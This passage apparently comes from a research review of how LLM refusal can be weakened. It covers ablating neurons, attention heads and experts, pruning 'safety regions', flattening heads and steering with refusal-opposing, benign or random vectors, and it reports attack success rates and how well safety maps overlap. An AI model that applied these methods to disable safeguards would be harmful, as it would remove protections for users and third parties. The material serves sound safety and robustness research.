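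Removing neurons can therefore reduce refusals far more than it increases the harm in the answers. Under the StrongREJECT rules, scores rose by an average of 6% in the Llama models, whose refusal rates fell by 54 percentage points, and by 31% in the Qwen models, whose refusal rates fell by 67 points. The Llama result looks much like Liu and colleagues' change of wording, but the Qwen result looks like a real, if partial, loss of the safeguard, so removal is not always harmless. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper gives two refusal rates, 90% and 43%, for the smallest Llama model with nothing removed. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the prompts they used to find the neurons, but those prompts can't affect an unaltered model.

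An experiment that zeroed and overrode the same neuron in the same model, and scored both results with the same content judge, would show how much of the conflict comes from the operation and how much from the choice of neuron. The closest comparison is in older work on attention heads.

### Attention heads

An attention head computes how much to draw from each earlier position in the text, then passes the resulting mixture to the residual stream. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled heads at either step. They flattened a head's attention so that it drew equally on every earlier position, or they scaled its output down to almost nothing, which amounts to removing the head. In Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening one head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's weights, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b,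 which is built on the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

When Zhou and colleagues chose heads by their effect on a whole set of harmful requests, flattening one to five of them raised the success rate by an average of 63 points on one test set and 68 on another, while scaling heads down raised it by 0 and 2 points. A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but its output no longer reflects which words matter, so later layers receive a misleading signal. A scaled-down head would instead leave a gap that other components might fill. Forcing a neuron to an abnormal value may work in a similar way to flattening.

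This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operation, because Zhou and colleagues tested each operation on the heads ranked highest using that operation, and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2 hardly overlapped. The two neuron studies also differed in both the operation and the neurons chosen. The success rate tended to peak at about three flattened heads and then fall, as the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as failure.

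Ordinary removal can weaken refusal if it takes out enough heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how strongly they wrote along the refusal direction, separately for each request. Removing a few dozen of the roughly 800 to 1,000 heads substantially increased harmful answers in two Llama and two Qwen models. With 50 heads removed, Llama-3-8B gave detailed answers to requests it had previously refused. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Huang and colleagues describe those in Zhou and colleagues' work as mainly early. Huang and colleagues then trained models so that refusal depended on more heads.

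Removing more attention heads from the older of the two Qwen models confused it, and more of its replies began with an apology for not understanding the request. No replies did this after 50 heads were removed, but 4% did after 100, 36% after 150 and 46% after 200. A judge that looks for "I'm sorry" would count these replies as refusals, so safety would appear to be recovering when the model was losing its ability to follow the question.

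Other attempts to break refusal by removing heads have failed. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) removed up to 20 top-ranked heads from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which changed at most one refusal per model. The result might differ from Huang and colleagues' because fewer heads were removed or because the heads were ranked differently.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applied a stricter standard to Qwen2.5-1.5B: removal had to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without similarly damaging answers to harmless prompts. Removing attention components never met this standard. Broad removal eliminated refusal phrases, but only because the model produced the same nonsense for harmful and harmless prompts. In a larger model, Phi-3-medium, removing attention from one layer at a time noticeably lowered refusal at only one layer, where it also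 reduced coherence. These tests did not remove neurons, so they are evidence only against refusal depending on a small set of attention heads or layers.

A small group of heads may still carry much of the refusal signal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that in three models, most heads contributed little to the refusal signals, and the stronger ones tended to contribute to both safety refusals and refusals due to missing knowledge. Removing heads to weaken safety refusals could therefore also make a model more likely to answer questions when it lacks the facts. However, a head can contribute to a signal without being necessary for it.

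### Before safety training

The evidence suggests that safety training mostly makes use of components that already exist. In the base versions of four Qwen3 models, which had not yet had safety training, the activations of the neurons Kazemi and colleagues studied already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. In three of the four, the base model's neuron responded to the harmful words themselves. After training, it responded at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

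Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. All the changes large enough to stand out were in the attention weights, and none were in their 50 neurons. They concluded that training had rerouted signals through existing neurons. Herring and colleagues found similar groups of late-layer neurons in base models. Removing them changed the content of answers but had no consistent effect on refusal. Most of those models refused only 2% to 35% of requests to begin with, so there was little refusal to remove.

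An older experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training works through attention. Zhou and colleagues restored only the base model's attention weights in a safety-trained Llama-2 model, and the hybrid stayed nearly as safe as the trained model. If changes to attention had created refusal, undoing them should have removed it. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 may have acquired refusal in different ways. But if a component was useful for recognizing harm before safety training, removing it may well damage more than refusal.

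### Experts

Mixture-of-experts models allow tests on whole experts, which are larger units than neurons or attention heads. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) cite earlier studies that forced or suppressed particular experts and mostly reached attack success rates of 20% to 40%. They instead steered GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE by subtracting a refusal direction from the output of a whole layer, then repeated the test with a direction computed from the output of one expert. This indicates how much of the refusal signal is available from a single expert, but it isn't removal, because the expert keeps running.

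At the same place in the network, steering with one expert's direction recovered 54% of the full effect on average. When the researchers could choose an expert elsewhere, the figure was 78%. These percentages divide one attack success rate by another and take no account of the harmful requests that a model answers without any steering. The success rates themselves, for tests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), give a clearer picture:

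| Model | No steering | Whole layer | One expert, same place | One expert, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46% | 92% | 45% | 88% |
| OLMoE | 64% | 90% | 87% | 91% |

In Mixtral, steering with one expert at the original location had no measurable effect, yet it is counted as recovering 49% of the effect. In OLMoE, steering with one expert worked almost as well as steering with the whole layer, but the unsteered model already answered nearly two thirds of the requests. The GPT-OSS result is the best evidence that a single expert can carry much of the refusal signal, because that model refused most requests before steering.

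Safety instructions in the system prompt weakened expert-level steering at the original location, reducing average recovery from 76% to 46%. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusal learned in training depends partly on the experts, while refusal prompted by instructions depends more on attention, but they did not test attention separately.

GPT-OSS was the only model in which steering with the directions of candidate "safety experts", those that the router favors for harmful requests, worked better than steering with the directions of randomly chosen experts. In Mixtral with a brief safety instruction, the randomly chosen experts did better, with an average success rate of 21% against 4%. Even in GPT-OSS, the router favored the experts it selected only slightly. The four selected for a token together held 15% of the routing probability, compared with 12.5% if the probability were spread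 evenly over all 32 experts. Marbut and colleagues think that the favored experts may detect harm while others produce the refusal, much like the separation between harm and refusal directions in the residual stream.

### Differences between model families

Liu and colleagues repeated the 50-neuron removal in other models. The table lists how much the gap between refusing and complying words shrank.

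| Model | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34–39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% |

Gemma-4 showed no effect either. Liu and colleagues attribute the result for Gemma-2 to an extra rescaling step after each part of a layer, which they think protects refusal from the loss of a few neurons. They may instead have removed the wrong neurons, since their standard ranking picks out irrelevant early ones in models with this design unless they correct for it. But the method did find neurons in Gemma-2-9B that mattered for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Removing 200 of them cut the corresponding gap by 58%. The lack of effect on refusal therefore probably reflects something about refusal in that model. This doesn't make Gemma-2 robust to other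 changes. Kazemi and colleagues tested no Gemma model, so we can't tell from their work whether an override would succeed on Gemma-2.

Model family only loosely predicts these differences. For example, the smallest Qwen model in the table lost about as much as Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues propose a better predictor, which is how much the last layer's feed-forward network adds to the refusal signal relative to what has already built up in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in the effect of removal. However, the ratio was 1.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-14B, although removal shrank their gaps by almost exactly the same amount.

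## Whether different methods find the same safety-critical parts

Developers can rely on interpretability to find the fragile parts of a model only if it identifies the same parts consistently. If two lists of harmful requests pick out different parts as most important for refusal, a developer who uses only one list might protect those parts and leave the others exposed. The neuron studies already gave reason to doubt this consistency, because the neurons that Liu and colleagues found depended heavily on which opening word they used to define refusal.

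### A sparse region for safety

A *safety region* is a set of weights, neurons or layers that a method identifies as responsible for safe behavior. Much of the interest in such regions goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). They scored how much each weight in two Llama-2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for answering ordinary ones. Weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary answers made up the safety region. In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model.

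The second scoring was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that ranked highest for refusal without sparing those that also served ordinary answers, the model stopped refusing entirely, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, below the score of about 0.38 expected from random guessing on these tests. The highest-ranked weights were therefore not a fragile site, because removing them also destroyed the model's usefulness.

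Even the filtered region only loosely meets the definition of a fragile site. It contains 3% of the model's seven billion weights, or about 200 million, and a fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. The success rates also come from a judge that checks only for refusal phrases. A second kind of change, removing ranks, did less damage. Ranks are simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix, and each one touches every entry in it. Removing about 2.5% of them made the model answer 71% of harmful requests under normal use, with accuracy still at 0.58.

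If refusal depended only on the safety region, freezing that region should protect refusal while the rest of the model is trained further. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusal.

| Share of weights frozen, by safety rank | Success rate after 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 94% |
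| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against very light training, so in this experiment, where refusal normally operates poorly predicted where it could be broken. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Other groups have reported that freezing the safety regions they identified does preserve refusal, so the result may depend on the method or the training data.

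### Measuring overlap

To compare two maps, researchers usually divide the number of components that they share by the number that appear in either. For any number of sets, this *overlap score*, also known as intersection over union, is

$\text{overlap}(S_1, \dots, S_n) = \dfrac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n|}$

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two sets of 100 weights that have half their weights in common score only 0.33, because they share 50 of the 150 different weights they contain between them.

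The score falls further as more sets are compared, because each added set can shrink the numerator or enlarge the denominator but never the reverse. Suppose ten sets of 100 weights all share the same 50, and the other 50 in each set are unique to it. Any two sets score 0.33, but all ten together score 50/550, or 0.09. If all ten shared 80 weights instead, each pair would score 0.67 and the ten together 80/280, or 0.29. A ten-way score of 0.29 can therefore occur even when the sets largely agree.

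It is also far above chance. If two methods each picked a fraction $q$ of a model's weights at random, their expected score would be about

$\dfrac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \dfrac{q}{2 - q}$

which is 0.005 when $q$ is 1% and 0.11 when $q$ is 20%. For ten random sets, the score would be effectively zero at 1% and about one in nine million at 20%. Beating chance is a low bar, however. Some weights are large or carry strong signals whatever the model is doing, and any sensible ranking will tend to pick them.

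### Four methods and ten datasets

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of stability. It proposes three criteria for a safety region. *Reliability* means that changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. *Locality* means that such changes leave other abilities alone. *Convergent identifiability* means that different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region. A small region that meets the first two criteria is a fragile site. Earlier work had checked reliability and locality to some extent, so Li and colleagues concentrated on convergent identifiability.

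The researchers used four published methods, each of which defines a safety region differently. The first ranks individual weights using either SNIP, which estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's loss (its error on the desired answer), or Wanda, which estimates the change in a layer's output. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of the weight matrices. NLSR works on the small extra matrices that a common form of fine-tuning adds to a model. SafeLayer identifies a set of consecutive layers. They ran the first three methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and SafeLayer on Llama, Gemma and Phi models.

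For each of the first three methods, the comparison used ten sets of harmful requests: the one from the original paper and nine samples from a larger public collection. A second run of the comparison excluded from every region the parts that the same method ranked as important for ordinary instructions.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After removing parts used for ordinary instructions |
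|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Added weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region, and that one may not exist. The first column of scores doesn't quite support a conclusion this strong, since ten-way scores of 0.3 to 0.7 are compatible with a substantial shared core. Even NLSR's score of 0.01 on Mistral, where it selected the top 20% of added weights, is far above chance. Some of the agreement behind Wanda's higher scores is built into the method, because its ranking depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every dataset.

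The second column is stronger evidence against a stable set of safety-specific parts. In Llama-2-7B, the neuron method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.16 after the removal of neurons that were also important for ordinary instructions. Suppose 100 neurons appear in at least one of the ten regions, and 62 of them appear in all ten. If the removal spared the other 38, only about 7 of the 62 could remain, because 7/(7 + 38) is about 0.16. If it took some of the 38 as well, even fewer of the 62 could remain. The scores therefore imply that at least about 88% of the shared neurons were also important for ordinary instructions. The same arithmetic gives at least about 82% in each of the other three models. The parts that stay the same across datasets are mostly ones that the model uses for ordinary instructions too, while those that look specific to safety change with the dataset.

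### How much the choice of requests matters

The ten scores also don't show how much the overlap can depend on one dataset. For the neuron method on Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time. When they started with the original dataset and then added the nine samples, the overlap appeared to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they added the original dataset last, the overlap dropped by 23.7%. The nine samples came from one collection and were nearly identical in meaning, while the original was slightly different. Testing only with repeated samples from one collection would probably have made the region look stable.

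Datasets limited to a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, made the differences larger. For the two weight rankings, regions overlapped more when the topics were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations come from only five topics, or ten pairs, and several could easily be due to chance. For the neuron method, which allowed 12 topics, the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.28). Topic therefore seems to explain some of the instability of the weight maps but little of the instability of the neuron maps.

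The layer method failed in a different way. Its first stage looks for the depth at which a model's activations begin to differ between harmful and harmless requests. Li and colleagues reproduced this pattern with little change across all ten datasets. The second stage is meant to locate the region's boundaries by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so the researchers tried a list of refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge, but neither reproduced the published results. With the GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with one researcher's own labels, two other sets of requests also gave different boundaries, and the refusal count in Llama-2 had several peaks instead of one. The models appear to start distinguishing harmful from harmless requests at a consistent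 depth, but that doesn't establish a well-defined block of safety layers.

Li and colleagues compared each method only with itself, so their scores don't show whether two methods agree. A set of layers also can't be compared with a set of weights by simple overlap. Where researchers have compared different rankings of the same units, the rankings have agreed poorly, as did the two lists of attention heads that Zhou and colleagues got from two ways of disabling a head.

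### Evidence for more stable maps

Another neuron method gives much more consistent results. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using a model's neuron activations, then kept the neurons the classifier relied on most. Across ten models, neurons found with two different sets of harmful requests overlapped by an average of 90.2%. When the classifier was retrained from a different random start, the average overlap was 76.8%, with a low of 63.3% in one Qwen model. These pairwise scores should be higher than ten-way scores, but 90.2% is still high.

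The neurons that the method finds so consistently are probably involved in recognizing harm. It selects neurons whose activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and many parts of a model carry information about whether a request is harmful. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B could separate the two kinds of request with over 95% accuracy. They also found that removing the most accurate heads broke refusal less effectively than removing their filtered weights. Behrouzi and colleagues made models much safer by training only their selected neurons, which suggests that these neurons are a good place to strengthen refusal but doesn't show that refusal fails when they are damaged.

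In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) also defend the claim of a compact and separate safety region. They used optimization to search for components whose removal would disable refusal, and found a set containing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing this set raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, and the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. By Li and colleagues' criteria, this is good evidence of reliability and fairly good evidence of locality. But finding one such set gives no reason to think that it's the only one, or that a search using different requests would find it again.

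Yu and colleagues go further and describe safety components as structurally separate from those for general ability. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found the opposite in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training and extracted the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping an equally large part along random directions, but it also preserved more of the harm. Removing the directions from a mixed training run reduced both the gain and the harm. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions, so they don't seem to be reserved for safety.

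The two results don't strictly conflict, since a set of components can be mostly separable even when the main directions of weight change are not. But Ponkshe and colleagues' finding does fit the overlap scores, because in both cases the strongest and most repeatable signals were general.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers who study how models store facts met a similar problem earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to change it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's input for the subject of a sentence (such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in"), then restored the original activations in a few neighboring layers at a time. They took a stronger recovery of the correct answer as a sign that those layers held more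 information about the fact. Separately, they edited the weights in one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer.

Edits to a fact were no more successful at layers that held more of it. At the layer the editing method normally uses, the correlation between how much of a fact the layer held and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding where each fact was stored raised this to 94.8%.

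Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer, leaving little for a fact's location to explain. But the high success rate still supports the main point, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success at a particular place is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues note that many researchers check their localization results by editing the place they identified, without testing whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

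These numbers don't apply to refusal, because overwriting a fact is a different task from disabling refusal, and GPT-J had no safety training. The reasoning still applies to safety regions. If removing a region ends refusal, that region is fragile, but others may be just as fragile.

### Super weights

A *super weight* is a single weight whose removal wrecks the whole model, and researchers can find the same ones repeatedly. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated earlier experiments by setting previously published super weights to zero in five models. They measured accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

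| Model | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

OLMo-7B was more damaged than it looks. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.6 to 42,024, so it could hardly have written a sensible sentence.

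In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues instead removed the two largest weights and found no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the result shows more clearly that size is a poor way to find super weights. The published super weights were found by looking for extreme activations, and the researchers didn't use that method on these five models.

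Super weights are far more stable than safety regions. In OLMo-1B, nine weights were among those producing the most extreme activations in every one of 1,000 text samples, and 58 were in at least one. The overlap score for the 1,000 sets of weights is therefore 9/58, or 0.16, about the same as for the filtered safety neurons, even though every set contains the same nine weights. This is a good reason to judge a map by what its shared components do as well as by its overlap score.

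The shared components here support language in general. Subramanian and colleagues didn't test refusal, but a model in this state can't give competent help with anything, harmful or not. Super weights are easy to identify consistently but fail the locality criterion. A ranking by overall importance would tend to put super weights at the top and fragile sites below them.

Importance doesn't predict how well a weight responds to training. Training only the 4,096 weights ranked most important in OLMo-1B lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, although that comparison was run only once.

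### Useful without being unique

A defender of safety maps could reply that a map needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation of how a network computed a simple logical function. They found many different circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections) that each reproduced the behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Since explanations aren't unique in networks with a handful of neurons, they probably aren't unique in networks with billions of weights either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept having multiple explanations and require only that an explanation let them predict or control what the network does.

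Maps can also be informative even when they vary with the method used to make them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the choices made in finding a circuit, such as the search objective, the way of removing components and the test prompts. The resulting circuits differed, but they agreed more than random circuits of the same size (an instability of 0.27 versus 0.42). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit reflects the whole procedure used to find it as well as the model, and that researchers seldom report how uncertain it is. On this view, a safety region is an estimate and should be reported with a margin of error, which most published ones lack.

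How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the map is for. An attacker who wants to break refusal needs only one region that works, even if another dataset would have led to a different one. A map that changes with the dataset is much less useful for protecting refusal by guarding particular weights, because the defender needs to know about every such region. If there are many alternative regions, any single map will leave some out. Similarly, the bits that attackers select in bit-flip studies are one working set and not necessarily the only one.

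Low overlap could also have a less worrying explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that the region may lack a sharp boundary, so different datasets identify the same core components and disagree only about those near the edge. Other components may also take over when some are frozen or removed, as in the hydra effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could remove a region found with one set of requests and test refusal on a very different set. If refusal failed equally on both sets, the regions would be interchangeable in practice, however few components they shared. Li and colleagues measured only which components the regions shared and left the link between overlap and safety to future work.

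## Steering experiments: refusal lost as a side effect

Researchers searching for safety regions all started from refusal and looked for the parts of a model it depends on. In steering experiments, a developer instead changes a model's activations for some unrelated purpose, and researchers check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Adding a vector

Steering adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream while the model runs:

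$h' = h + \alpha v$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the opposite way. The vector usually represents a trait. In a common method called contrastive activation addition, researchers write multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays the trait and another doesn't. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer, keeping the text identical up to the answer letter, and average the differences in activations. Features from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as steering vectors.

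Steering takes far less compute than retraining, and a developer can turn it on or off, or change the vector, for each user. People have used it to make models more truthful, less sycophantic, better at following a set format and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

A vector chosen for one purpose can also move the stream in unintended directions. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the refusal component $\hat r \cdot h$ by $\alpha\,(\hat r \cdot v)$. In the invented example used earlier, $\hat r$ was (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the activation (5, 7, 0) had a refusal component of 3. Suppose a developer wants a larger middle entry and adds $v$ = (−1, 2, 1) at strength 2. The activation becomes (3, 11, 2), which has the larger middle entry, but the refusal component falls from 3 to 0.2.

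### Harmless aims, harmful answers

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors with aims that a developer might well have. One was meant to make models more willing to help, and the other to make them produce valid JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors came from harmless data, and both worked. The first reduced Gemma-7B's refusals from 18 to 1 out of 100 harmless instructions. The second raised the share of valid JSON output from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B, and by 6 and 12 percentage points in the other two models.

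The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with no jailbreak. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 2% of them without steering and to 38.5% with the helpfulness vector. In return, its refusals of harmless instructions fell only from 2 in 100 to none. This result isn't very surprising, because the helpfulness vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The researchers computed it from harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying openings, so using it resembles the experiments of Arditi and colleagues. The JSON vector is more informative, since a data format has no obvious connection to safety. It raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

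Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated jailbreak against Llama-2-7B succeeded on 77% of requests without steering, 95% with helpfulness steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. The success rates of two other jailbreaks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but these were tested on only 50 requests, so the smallest gain amounts to two more successes.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few words of an answer. The steered and unsteered models' token probabilities differed most at the start of the answer, especially for harmful requests. A vector that makes "Sure" or an opening brace more likely makes "Sorry" less likely, and the model tends to continue the way it began. This fits the earlier finding that the first word largely determines whether a model refuses. Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the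 harmless region of a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, but this is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Overlap with the refusal direction could explain why some harmless vectors weaken refusal and others don't. In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared safety regions.) Their vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They measured attack success rates on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

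When the requests were unmodified, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points. With the templates, the changes ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall. It was hard to predict a trait's effect from its name. Sycophancy generally raised the success rate, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

The researchers summarized each vector's effect as the change in attack success rate per unit of strength, and compared it with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction:

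$\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3} \approx \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r)$

The table covers the template that dictates how the answer must begin. This template produced the clearest pattern. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine explains. The last two columns give the average absolute change in the success rate for the original vectors and for the same vectors without their refusal component.

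| Model | $R^2$ | Change, original vectors | Change, refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.02 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 7B | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.91 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.88 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation, and vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised the success rate. The exception, Qwen 3B, may provide little evidence about the theory, because steering hardly changed its success rate and left almost no variation to explain. The samples are small, however. The reported p-value for Qwen 3B implies that the regression used only about nine vectors.

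Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because $\gamma_1$ grew steadily in magnitude, from −37 in Llama 7B to −193 in Qwen 32B. That comparison is less reliable because the cosine ignores a vector's length, the vectors weren't scaled to a common length, and a longer vector has more effect at the same strength.

The last column of the table seems to conflict with the high $R^2$ values. If the refusal component caused the changes, removing it from the vectors should have nearly eliminated them. Averaged over all three kinds of prompt, removing it reduced the changes by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. But a strong correlation is compatible with a weak effect of removal. Suppose, for example, that refusal depends equally on five directions, and that any vector opposing one of them opposes the other four just as much.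 The cosine with the one known direction would then predict every vector's effect perfectly, but removing that direction would eliminate only a fifth of the effect.

The researchers offer much the same explanation, citing the several directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. They add that later layers could recreate the refusal component after it is removed from the vector. In the version of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* published in July 2026, the abstract attributes the effect to a "subspace" of refusal, replacing the word "directions" in the March version.

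### Random and benign vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, had already reported results that are harder to explain by overlap. They steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with random vectors, which represent no concept. Without steering, the models answered none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests harmfully. Random steering raised the rate of harmful answers to 1–13% according to the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, or 2–27% according to the first version.

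These failures don't come from a general loss of ability. In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the MMLU exam score by less than one point, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. People who checked 100 answers the judge had flagged as harmful agreed with 94 of its verdicts. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of requests in the fraud category but to only 0.1% in the categories for sexual content and economic harm.

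The researchers also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder built for Llama-3.1-8B, and the overall rate was again about 4.6%. In a direct comparison on a single request, features did 1 to 4 points more damage than random vectors. The most harmful features had innocent meanings, such as brand identity, lists of options or verbs like "might" and "could". A feature for Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request that it normally refused.

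Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that 353 of the 1,000 features and 387 of the random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests. These counts add little to the 4.6% average, though they sound more alarming. If every vector had an independent 4.6% chance of breaking refusal on each request, about 490 in 1,000 would do so on at least five.

Under the same assumption, only about 9 of the 1,000 features would have failed to break refusal on any request, and none would have come close to breaking it on 35. In fact, 183 failed to break it on any, and the most harmful feature broke it on 35. Some features are therefore more dangerous in general than others, although none broke refusal on every request. Whether a feature broke refusal in one category of harm did little to predict whether it would do so in another. The researchers conclude that developers can't screen out dangerous features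 by testing them on a few harmful requests.

They also argue that the refusal direction can't explain the damage. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity with that direction of only 0.027, and the seven most harmful ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. A vector that suppressed refusal itself should have worked across categories, and these vectors didn't.

### Whether a long vector could still matter

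A random vector almost never points along the refusal direction. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016, and only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine above 0.05 or below -0.05. Yet hundreds of vectors in every 1,000 broke refusal on several requests.

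But a cosine says nothing about length, and these vectors were long. In the main tests, they had half to three quarters of the average length of the activations they were added to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has length 100 and a refusal component of 10. A random vector of length 75 that points slightly against refusal changes that component by

$75 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{64}\right) \approx -1.2$

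so it falls from 10 to 8.8. That might be enough to tip a request that the model only just refuses, but probably not one that it refuses firmly.

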